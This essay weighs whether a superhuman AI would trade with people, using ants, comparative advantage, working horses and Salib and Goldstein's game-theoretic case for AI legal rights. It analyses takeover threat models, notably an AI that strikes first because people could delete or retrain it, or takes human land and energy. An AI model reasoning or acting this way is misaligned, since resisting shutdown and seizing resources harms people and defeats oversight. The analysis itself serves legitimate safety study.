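AI pulled furthest ahead in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released results from an internal model. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, and Fortnow reckons that theoretical computer science made more progress that day than in the previous three decades. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model a single attempt of about three hours at each of about 4,000 problems. The model therefore failed on roughly nine in ten, though whole communities of mathematicians had spent years on these problems.

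At first almost nobody could follow the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof since about 2009. On the night of the release she told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its central construction was "some alien craziness". Her reaction suggests a gap in understanding somewhat like the one between ants and the people building a dam.

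But by 30 October she had studied the proof with several colleagues, including Håstad and Subhash Khot, who first stated the conjecture, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the announcement of a two-hour talk in which she would explain the proof to others in the field, after two talks on it that week in Berkeley. She had summarized the main innovation as a new way of encoding information, which she called "Hadamard with a noise test", and identified parts of the proof that might be useful elsewhere.

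Much the same happened with other results:

- The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best methods took a number of steps that grows roughly as the square of the list's length, and experts widely believed that no method could do substantially better. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a note that Gasarch had written two years earlier, in which he shared this belief. An internal Anthropic model proved it false in October, along with a similar belief about shortest paths in networks. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then wrote up the result, and according to her note on the write-up (October 2026) they both simplified and strengthened it.
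- The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. It held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in late October. Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed at simplicity over the best possible numbers, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation still.
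- The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster a quantum computer can be on certain problems. A start-up's research system proved it using an unreleased Anthropic model. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, organise the proof into four main steps and relate each to existing work. They gave up some precision to bring out the ideas. In Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the conjecture's co-author says that he hasn't yet understood the proof himself, but that human experts have.

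People found these proofs strange and badly written, but they could take them apart, explain them to colleagues and in some cases improve them, which ants cannot do with a dam. They could also ask a model questions when they got stuck. Ants cannot ask the engineer anything, which matters for trade as well. This is good evidence for Vinding and for the general-learner argument, at least about the AI of 2026, because the machines found ideas that people had missed for decades and people could still learn them.

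Human proofs can be just as hard to understand. Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous ones, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result, even after hearing their authors give talks on them. So a paper that most experts can't understand at first isn't a sign of intelligence above the human level.

The evidence on speed points the other way. If each of the 372 results took four experts a month to digest, all of them would take 124 years of expert work. The model's 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours of machine time, which enough copies running in parallel could finish in an afternoon. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch predicts that people will eventually read, understand and rewrite the proofs, but he adds "This will take time" to nearly every item in his forecast.

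In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about twelve years. Nobody will read it that way, since a program can check it without human readers and the underlying ideas are presumably much shorter. But Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects people to take years to reconstruct those ideas for themselves, because mathematicians move "only at biological speeds". Four days after that proof, OpenAI settled exactly how fast the time needed to multiply large grids of numbers must grow. Aaronson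 (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he had never expected the lower limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in his field.

So the mathematicians, unlike ants, can understand any one of these results if they care enough about it, but they are falling further behind on the results as a whole.

This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, Moshkovitz had help from GPT-6 Astra, and Blanc and his colleagues had help from Anthropic's public models. That works while the models are trying to help, but people couldn't rely on explanations from an AI with something to hide. Second, mathematics favours the weaker party more than most fields do, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Lean lets people be confident in a result before anyone understands it, but no comparable tool exists for business plans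 or defence policies. Even Lean has weak points, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to certify something false, though he sees no sign that this has happened.

The results are also little evidence of power, because a machine can be far better at mathematics than anyone alive without being able to act on the physical world. The number of steps in the new method for 3SUM grows as the length of the list to the power 1.9992 instead of 2. On a list of a trillion numbers, that saves about 2% of the steps, ignoring any other differences between the two methods. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas.

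### Ordinary work

The models of 2026 were much less impressive outside mathematics. One way to check this is to give them tasks from people's actual jobs and repeat the test regularly. *How close is AI to taking my job*, from the research group Epoch AI, tries this with its writer's own job and argues for more such testing, since benchmarks all seem to run into the same bottlenecks.

The Remote Labor Index applies much the same idea to freelance work. It gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, producing acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

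AI could prove theorems that no one had been able to prove, but when it took on a freelance project, it usually failed to produce work that a client would accept. This is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted. Some of this difference may be due to the models rather than the tasks, because the big proofs came from unreleased models and the freelance scores came from other models.

By the same rule, neither the proofs nor the failures show whether AI has general intelligence. But finishing a freelance project requires working out what the client wants, carrying the job through many steps and noticing when the result isn't good enough. An AI would probably need the same abilities in a long conflict with people, more than it would need skill with prime numbers. For now people seem to be better at them, which is one reason nobody is in the position of Hawking's ants today, whether or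 not AI is indifferent to us.

People may not keep their advantage at remote work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the index first appeared, and it had risen more than sixfold by the time Fable 5 took the test. We can't tell from these scores whether the last human advantages will go quickly, slowly or not at all, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that some will survive as long as brains and computers differ. The advantages worth watching would help people stop an AI's plan they didn't like. If AI overtook people in those and kept its speed and its ability to copy itself, people might understand everything it did and still be too late to prevent it.

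## Why people do not trade with ants

People who can't prevent an AI's plan might still be able to offer it something in exchange for choosing another. The standard reply is "we don't trade with ants". On this view, ants have nothing that people want, and if they did, people would just take it.

In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that ants could do a lot of work that people would gladly pay for, and that people don't hire them because the two can't communicate. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so if an AI refuses to trade with people, it will have to be for some other reason.

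Grace thinks the reply treats trade as a swap of things with a fixed value, such as coins or land, which a stronger party can often take by force. But most of what ants could offer is labour, such as cleaning pipes, which people could not get by killing them.

### What a million ants would charge

Grace lists many jobs that ants could do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue to a crack, checking inside a wall for smoke or rot, and digging a tunnel for a garden pipe. Farmers have used ants against other insects since about 400 AD, but not through any agreement with the ants.

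To work out a wage, she starts from 2 milligrams of food per ant per day. A million ants would eat 2 kilograms a day, which costs about $3 if the food is sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, because they feed others in the colony, so she guesses it would take $5 a day to attract them.

Grace bases her estimate of the ants' work on meat ants, which can strip a carcass of meat in a few weeks. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. Grace reckons that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a shredded bread roll, or about 50 grams, so a colony could clear the floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour, so $5 buys less than nine minutes.

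The two halves of this estimate fit together poorly. A million ants that eat 2 kilograms a day must normally bring home at least that much, nearly thirty times the 70 grams that the meat ants moved. Either a million ants could clean far more than one cafeteria, or a colony that moves 70 grams is much smaller and would work for much less than $5. Either correction makes the ants a better bargain, so the rough numbers don't weaken her argument. She also picked a job that people do fairly well, and ants should have a bigger advantage inside a pipe.

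Language may not be the only obstacle, however. Grace allows that ants might lack the concepts needed for a deal, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. This concession weakens her argument somewhat, because if ants can't understand or keep an agreement, the capability gap is part of the reason people don't trade with them, and even perfect translation wouldn't help.

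She answers that a useful deal needs very few concepts. Suppose people could tell the ants in a house just one thing, that leaving at once would get them a plate of honey in the garden, or even just that it would save their lives. Both sides would gain, because the ants would survive and the people would be rid of them without the trouble of killing them. Whether an AI would think in concepts that people can't grasp is a separate question.

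This works well for ants in a kitchen but less well for the ants in Hawking's valley. A householder gains when the ants leave because killing them takes effort. The engineer gains nothing, because the water will kill them without any extra effort. An engineer who did not care about them at all would therefore have no reason to send the message. People are harder to get rid of than ants, so an AI might well prefer that they move, but an AI that wanted the whole surface of the Earth would leave them no land to move to.

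Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people can't, while AI will probably at some point do everything that people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if ants could talk. She points out that AI could become very powerful before this happens, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. An AI might even want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to ants.

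She also considers the objection that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless, so ants still show how people treat useless creatures. She finds this "sort of right", but a creature that can communicate has something to offer even without skills, because it can agree to get out of the way. Part of her worry is that people have the details of the ant comparison wrong, even if their conclusion about AI is correct.

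Her essay therefore gives good reason not to use how people treat ants as evidence of how AI would treat people who can negotiate, but much weaker reason to expect the negotiations to succeed.

### Animals that can take instructions

Several readers tested Grace's argument by considering animals that people can communicate with. A commenter called Robin pointed out that people do trade with monkeys. Researchers have traded with them in experiments, and monkeys in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them in exchange for snacks. Robin concluded that communication is about all that trade requires.

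Other cases suggest that trade requires more than communication. Dogs understand many instructions, and some earn large sums for their trainers by appearing in films, but the dogs themselves are rewarded with treats. Over thousands of years, people bred wolves into animals that obey rather than negotiating with those that refused to cooperate. The most serious counterexample is slavery, since slave owners could talk well enough with the people they enslaved and used this ability to give them orders.

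Grace can accept all of this. She claims that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, which implies that communication is necessary for trade, not that it is sufficient. But people who say "we don't trade with ants" can then use slaves and dogs as their examples instead, without weakening their argument.

For trade to happen, it must be possible and also take fewer resources than getting rid of the other party, and new technology can change which option takes fewer. In a later forum discussion, someone suggested that people and mosquitoes would both gain from a deal in which people supplied stored animal blood and mosquitoes stopped biting them. Feeding mosquitoes would probably take fewer resources than eradicating them, so even someone who cared nothing for them would prefer the deal, but it fails because nobody can propose it to a mosquito. A commenter replied that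 people are becoming powerful enough to eradicate mosquitoes and might do so even if they could trade with them. The commenter added that an AI would have to spend resources on killing people only once, and could then use the energy they had been taking up more or less forever.

The same reasoning leads to the strongest reply to Grace, which concerns timing. One reader agreed that an AI at about the human level would trade with useful companies and institutions, and that a somewhat stronger one might still trade a fair amount, but argued that an AI that could do everything human civilisation does, and was starting to build solar collectors around the Sun, would have little reason to keep trading. A similar point came up in a forum discussion of dogs. Wolves may have done quite well out of their early dealings with people, who were then not much more powerful than wolves.

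The reader who raised the timing problem also suggested ways trade could still help. People might bargain while AI is weak for a tiny share of the universe later, if they could tell whether the AI would keep its word. Contracts and threats raise their own problems. Or an AI trained on human writing might develop a taste for authentic human goods, as rich people pay extra for handwoven shawls. It might even just like having people around, though that would be closer to running a zoo than to trade. The AI would need to like people as they are, and Soares doubts an AI's affection would take that form.

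Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote MIRI's introduction to extinction risk, gave a harsher version of the timing argument in the comments on Grace's essay. He argued that people can carry things and solve problems but are the best equipment for very few goals, so people kept only for their usefulness would "inevitably be phased out". He also doubts there would be a stage when an AI could take control but would still do better by keeping its human workers.

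A commenter called Teddy replied that AI currently can't do anything without people, and that he had yet to hear how that would change. This is a fair point about the present, since people have to mine the copper and repair the power lines, and an AI that killed them too early would shut itself down. But the AI wouldn't have to end this dependence alone, because companies have a commercial reason to automate mines and power stations, and each success reduces it.

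Bensinger may also be wrong about the order of events. An AI could become good enough at one thing, such as breaking into computers, to overpower people before it could replace most of their labour. It would then have a reason to keep them working, although the history of slavery suggests that it wouldn't have to pay them much.

### Parts and proofs

In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. People often apply this result to AI, where it seems to guarantee that an AI better than humans at everything would still gain from trading with them.

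Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 machine parts or 100 proofs, and a person can make either 1 part or a tenth of a proof. The AI is a hundred times better at making parts and a thousand times better at proofs. But the AI gives up one proof for every part it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a proof. So although the person is worse at making both, they have a comparative advantage in parts, meaning that they give up less of other goods to make each one.

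Suppose they trade at half a proof per part. The person spends an hour making a part and gets half a proof for it, five times what he could have proved in that hour. The AI gives half a proof for a part that would have taken it as long to make as a whole proof, so it gains half a proof. Both are better off at any rate between a tenth of a proof and one proof per part.

So far the example has left out the food and shelter the person needs to stay alive. These take land and energy, which we can suppose the AI could use to produce 3 proofs an hour. Trading with him gains the AI only half a proof an hour, so it would gain more by taking his land and energy.

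The person can't save himself by accepting less for his work. If he accepts a tenth of a proof, the least he would take, the AI gains 0.9 of a proof an hour. Even if the AI forced him to work for nothing, it would gain only one proof an hour, because it could make each part itself by giving up one proof. An AI that gave his welfare no weight would gain more by taking what he lives on.

The example also shows why an AI might trade while it is weak and stop later. This could happen if the AI gets better at parts and proofs in the same proportion, and also gets better at using the person's land and energy, while the person's abilities stay the same.

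| AI's output per hour (parts or proofs) | AI's gain from an hour's trade, in proofs | AI's gain from taking the land and energy, in proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 30 |

The gain from trade stays the same, because the AI always gives up one proof to make a part. The gain from taking keeps growing, and at this price it exceeds the gain from trade once the AI can make about 17 parts an hour. The person's comparative advantage is the same in every row. Becoming more productive himself would help him, and several economists expect AI to make people more productive.

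Dealing with people also takes time. An AI that makes 100 proofs an hour makes half a proof in 18 seconds. If an hour's trade gains it half a proof, it loses by trading when explaining the job, waiting for the part and checking it take longer than that. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to a toddler who offers to cook your dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. You would probably rather cook it yourself, even though the toddler surely has a comparative advantage in something.

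Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to the hope of buying sunlight from a superintelligence, which he compares to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault would have to want the cookie and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's view, the usual arithmetic of gains from trade assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, even if it produces less than it takes to sustain. Europeans who reached the Americas could have grown richer by trading peacefully, and they did trade, but the land was often worth more to them than the labour of the people living on it.

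*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* questions a different assumption, that each side can refuse to trade and be left alone. In Ricardo's model, each country has this option, so it refuses any deal that would make it worse off than being left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still benefit from having the Portuguese make whatever they were relatively best at. But whether this was good for the Portuguese would depend on him, because they could no longer refuse. Similarly, the ants would accept Grace's offer because it is better than being killed, but they would have been happier if people had left them alone in the kitchen.

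These objections leave Ricardo's theorem intact. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage almost always applies but doesn't settle the question people care about. It determines who should do which task to produce the most, and has nothing to do with what anyone gets paid. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and 78% can't afford a healthy diet, though presumably they all have a comparative advantage in something.

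*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people if other guarantees already protect them, but that it adds no security without those guarantees.

### What happened to working horses

Horses are a better guide than ants to what happens to a useful party when a machine can do its work. They could follow instructions, and people fed and housed them in return for their labour. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses as early as 1966. In *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (December 2012), Marginal Revolution asked economists where exactly the model fails.

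For a long time, new technology was good for horses. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes nearly 6,000 years in which growing human wealth and skill gradually raised the demand for them. Some people predicted that canals, railways or bicycles would make horses redundant, and for decades they were wrong.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why horses kept working in transport after canals and railways arrived. A horse towing a barge can move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to put most cart horses out of work. But canals made transport so much cheaper that people sent far more goods. Railways threatened horses more directly. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. However, passengers and freight still had to get to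 and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually replace horses at nearly everything. Early tractors couldn't, and a 1915 sales booklet said farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. But the machines kept improving, and by 1960 the American horse population was 85% below its peak.

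Comparative advantage didn't save horses, as an example in the same essay shows. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who gives the horse one acre frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the daily cost of keeping the horse, the farmer is better off without it.

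The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which partly offset the competition from tractors, but the value of a horse's work fell even faster. When a reader asked why, the essay's author was unsure, but suggested that the other costs of keeping a horse may have mattered more. A horse also needed a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time, and tractors made none of these much cheaper. Likewise, if AI made food nearly free, people would still have to pay for housing and land.

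Lowenstein puts more weight on the land. People were fond of horses, and still are, but not fond enough to keep using huge areas to grow their feed. Christiano's condition therefore failed in practice, and people's concern did not save most of the horses.

Most horses did not go to the glue factories that Yudkowsky writes about. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, and federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 of them, or 6%. The share rose later but stayed below half. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and the population fell largely because those animals died without being replaced. This was much gentler than flooding an anthill. But if the human population shrank by 85% because nobody could afford children, few people would call it a good outcome, even though there had been no massacre.

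The number of horses has fallen since 1890 by 40% worldwide and 90% in Europe, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says American numbers have recovered from about 4.5 million in 1959 to 6.65 million. Racing and pony rides require horses, and many people keep horses because they like them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, divides the surviving horses into those that stayed useful and those that somebody loved. It argues that people can't stay useful to a superintelligence, which could always find a better use for their matter and energy, so they would have to rely on its caring about them.

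### Whether people are like horses

Most economists reject Leontief's comparison, at least as a forecast. Edwards (2026) reports that two Goldman Sachs analysts took up Leontief's question in January 2026. Edwards's answer to how worried people should be about a job apocalypse is "Quite, but not too much". Economists who are optimistic about human work generally accept what happened to horses but think people have advantages that horses lacked.

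The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, relied on comparative advantage. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* summarizes this kind of argument. People have limited time and AI has limited computing power. As long as that limit holds, computing power used for one job can't be used for another, so people can keep jobs that AI could do better but lacks the computing power to take on. When Smith republished his post in 2026, he stressed that he had only claimed that plentiful, well-paid human work was possible. He also admits that there would be a problem if people had to outbid AI for electricity and land, which is what happens to the person whose land would yield 3 proofs.

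*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) describes three differences between people and horses. First, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute has the same advantage at every task, so an AI worth ten programmers would also have to be worth ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even people with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other, so it would be surprising if people and machines were.

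People and AI are probably imperfect substitutes too, but that may not protect people. The tractor in the example was five times better than the horse at ploughing and ten times better at hauling, so it was not a perfect substitute, but the farmer still got rid of the horse. A reader replying to *What About The Horses?* thinks the decisive fact about engines was that factories could mass-produce them. Copying an AI takes about 20 minutes, so a person's advantage at some task would have to outweigh the far greater time and cost of raising a new worker.

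Tabarrok's second difference is that people can use new technology and horses can't. A farmer with a tractor grows so much more food than one with a horse that he can still make a living when food is cheap. This is a more convincing reason for optimism, because human productivity can rise along with the machines'.

How fast it would have to rise is something one can estimate. The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a model in the comments, in which total output is

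*A* × *L*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3) + *B* × *R*.

*L* is human labour and *K* is the equipment people work with, while *R* is equipment that works by itself. *A* and *B* measure how good the technology is in each case. The exponents are conventional values. Owners can put their money into either kind of equipment, so they keep moving it until the last dollar earns the same in both. When *B* rises, they move money out of tools for people and into robots, and the people left with fewer tools produce less. Working this through, the wage is proportional to

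*A*^(3/2) ÷ *B*^(1/2).

Wages therefore fall unless the technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If *A* grows by 2% a year and *B* by 10%, wages fall by roughly 2% a year and halve in about 35 years. If *A* grows by 4% instead, wages rise. The model leaves out a lot, but it shows that using tools helps people only if the tools made for them improve fast enough.

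Which tasks AI takes over also matters. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but the effects on wages and employment were opposite. When automation removes the simpler parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, and less expert workers drop out. This protects the expert workers only as long as there is expert work that AI can't do.

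The third difference is that people own the AIs, and will spend what they earn from them on things that other people make. Brian Albrecht develops this into a test in *You are not a horse* (2026). Human labour would become worthless only if no spending paid for human work at any stage, from growing the coffee to cleaning the café. Suppose AI does all the work in 85% of the economy, and the remaining 15% goes to things such as surgery, live music and care for the elderly, where human labour makes up at least 30% of the value. Workers would then still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income.

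The 4.5% depends on two numbers that Albrecht made up for the illustration. Also, a small share of a huge economy can be a lot of money. If workers now get about 60% of income, a 4.5% share would give them the same total pay in an economy about 13 times larger.

Albrecht's evidence that people will keep wanting human work is fairly good for the present. As people grow richer, they spend more of their income on services, which tend to employ many people. In one set of experiments, people would pay 44% more for a human-made artwork if others couldn't have it, but only 21% more for an AI-made one.

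Philip Trammell doubts that this preference can keep labour's share of income high forever, though Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how it could. If people eventually tire of everything machines make, even a mild taste for human performers could take nearly all their spending. He thinks this unlikely, partly because enjoying human work takes time. People at a concert give up an evening of AI entertainment that might be better in every way except that it isn't human. Similarly, most people wouldn't go back to slow, bumpy travel by horse even if it were free. He expects labour's share to fall towards zero eventually, though wages might still rise.

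Albrecht and Trammell disagree about what rich people will buy, so both assume that people will be rich and that somebody will own the AIs. If people own the AIs, they may live very well even if their own labour is worth almost nothing, unlike horses, which did not own the tractors that replaced them. But a superintelligence that had taken control would keep its own income, and it would have no reason to spend any of it on concerts or hand-woven shawls unless it liked them.

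## Whether people and AI could bargain under law

An AI that had taken control could keep everything it earned, but no AI is in that position yet. Today's systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair, and companies and governments decide what they are allowed to do. The ants in Hawking's valley have no such power over the engineer. He needs their land, but they can't refuse to give it up, and his turbines don't depend on their work. The analogy leaves out this difference because it starts with a builder who already has everything else he needs.

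Some German ants have legal protection, but only because people decided to grant it. People, unlike ants, could bargain with AI for their own legal protection, at least while they have something to withhold.

### What each side gets without a deal

Bargaining power is what a party can offer or withhold, compared with what the other side would get without an agreement. Even a good tenant has little bargaining power if the landlord has ten other applicants. If people and AI reached no agreement, the result could be a war.

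Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). In it, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

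The same reasoning works for other odds. If the AI would win with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of everything, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and will not accept less. People can therefore get at most 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) from a deal, and they should accept no less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

| AI's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | Least the AI would accept | What a deal could leave people |
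|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 1–21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1–2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | nothing |

The last row of the table corresponds to the ants' situation. If a war would be destructive, people who would almost certainly lose it could still get up to a fifth of everything, because the AI would do better to give them that much than to fight. If the AI could win without much damage, people with the same chance of winning could get only 2%. So their share depends on how much damage a war would do, as well as on their chance of winning it.

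### Why both sides might strike first

Salib and Goldstein think present law makes a war between people and AI likely. They consider an AI whose goals differ somewhat from people's and which can anticipate what people will do. It is also "moderately powerful", meaning that people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of beating them. The company that made it owns it, and would gladly replace an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the police and courts would side with the company. The AI can't achieve its goals if someone deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to act first. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act before it does.

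Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with made-up payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For people, "attacking" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking whether or not people attack, and the same is true for people in reverse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back.

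The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used, attacks use up some of the available resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does. Salib and Goldstein also treat all people as one player and all AIs as another. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If a surprise attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

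The AI in this game attacks largely because people can switch it off, whereas Hawking's engineer has nothing to fear from the ants. People's leverage over the AI gives it a reason to bargain with them, but also a reason to get rid of them.

### How contracts could make peace pay

No court could enforce a promise between people and AI not to fight each other, because if the AI broke the promise and won, no people would be left to sue.

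Giving the AI a right not to be deleted does little better in the model. People would still want to make it work for them, and any protection they gave it would come out of what they gained from that work. Suppose they gain 5,000 and give up 1,500 of it to treat the AI better. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting the AI brings in only 3,999, no such arrangement works, because the AI needs at least 1,000 and people need at least 3,000. The AI might also doubt that people would keep treating it better once they no longer had to.

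Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, which corporations already have. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power. It needs all three rights because a contract is little use to an AI if its maker can empty its bank account, or if a customer can threaten to smash its computers unless it lowers the price.

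A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine because both sides and the court will still exist if one side breaks it. Trade also benefits both sides and, unlike a war to the finish, can be repeated indefinitely. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 a side gets from a successful surprise attack.

Peace isn't guaranteed even then. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

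They cite some encouraging evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all these people needed much the same things to live, and neither side was about to become far more capable than the other.

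Companies might also have little incentive to build an AI that could resign. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview for a podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2025) suggests that they would struggle to profit from one. Salib replies that the AI could owe its makers perhaps 15 or 20% of its revenue until their investors had earned a hundredfold return.

### When the trading might end

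The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 ÷ (1 − *δ*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. So if each trade has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, no number of trades is enough. With one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance per year that trade will end. The 20% comes from invented payoffs and shouldn't be taken literally, but any other payoffs would also produce a limit of this kind. An AI that was improving quickly might well expect to go past it.

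Another assumption of the model is that an attacker loses everything it has already earned from trade. In the three-round version in the appendix, each round of cooperation yields 4 and a surprise attack yields 10 in total, whenever it comes. Cooperating throughout yields 12, so neither side attacks. But an AI that kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds would get 18 by attacking in the third. A war might destroy some of those earnings, but there is no obvious reason why it would destroy them all. If the attacker keeps them, cooperation is the better choice only while the remaining trade is worth more than an immediate attack. It can be if the relationship is open-ended, but not if both sides can foresee its end.

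Filan objected that AIs are easier to improve than people, so both sides might foresee a day when AIs no longer need people. People would then want to strike before that day, and the AIs would want to strike before people did. Salib agreed that if that day were near and predictable, war would start now, and he said people should be "medium worried" about such problems. His main answer was that the day is hard to predict, because comparative advantage could keep people useful even after AIs are better at everything. He briefly considered whether it might be safer for nobody to investigate the question, but on balance he would rather know. Such a peace would not be very secure if one side were exceptionally good at prediction, because it depends on neither side knowing when it will end.

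People may still have good reasons not to strike first. Suppose they have an even chance of winning a war today but expect to be in the fourth row of the first table later, where the AI would win easily. Fighting now would give them 40% of everything on average, and a deal later would give them at most 2%. Trade would have to make the total 20 times larger for the later share to be worth as much, which is possible if AIs speed up science and industry enough. The 40% also averages an even chance of getting 80% or being destroyed, and most people would give up a lot to avoid that gamble.

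The AI has an even better reason to wait, because its position improves every year. But an AI that expected to win easily later would also trade peacefully until then, so years of honest dealing wouldn't show that it meant to continue.

### An AI that can ignore the courts

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights are useless with an AI that can defeat people with almost no loss to itself. They write that if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that strong, "We are dead either way." But they think only an extraordinarily powerful AI could do this, because it would have to be nearly certain of winning and to win before people could wreck the things it wanted.

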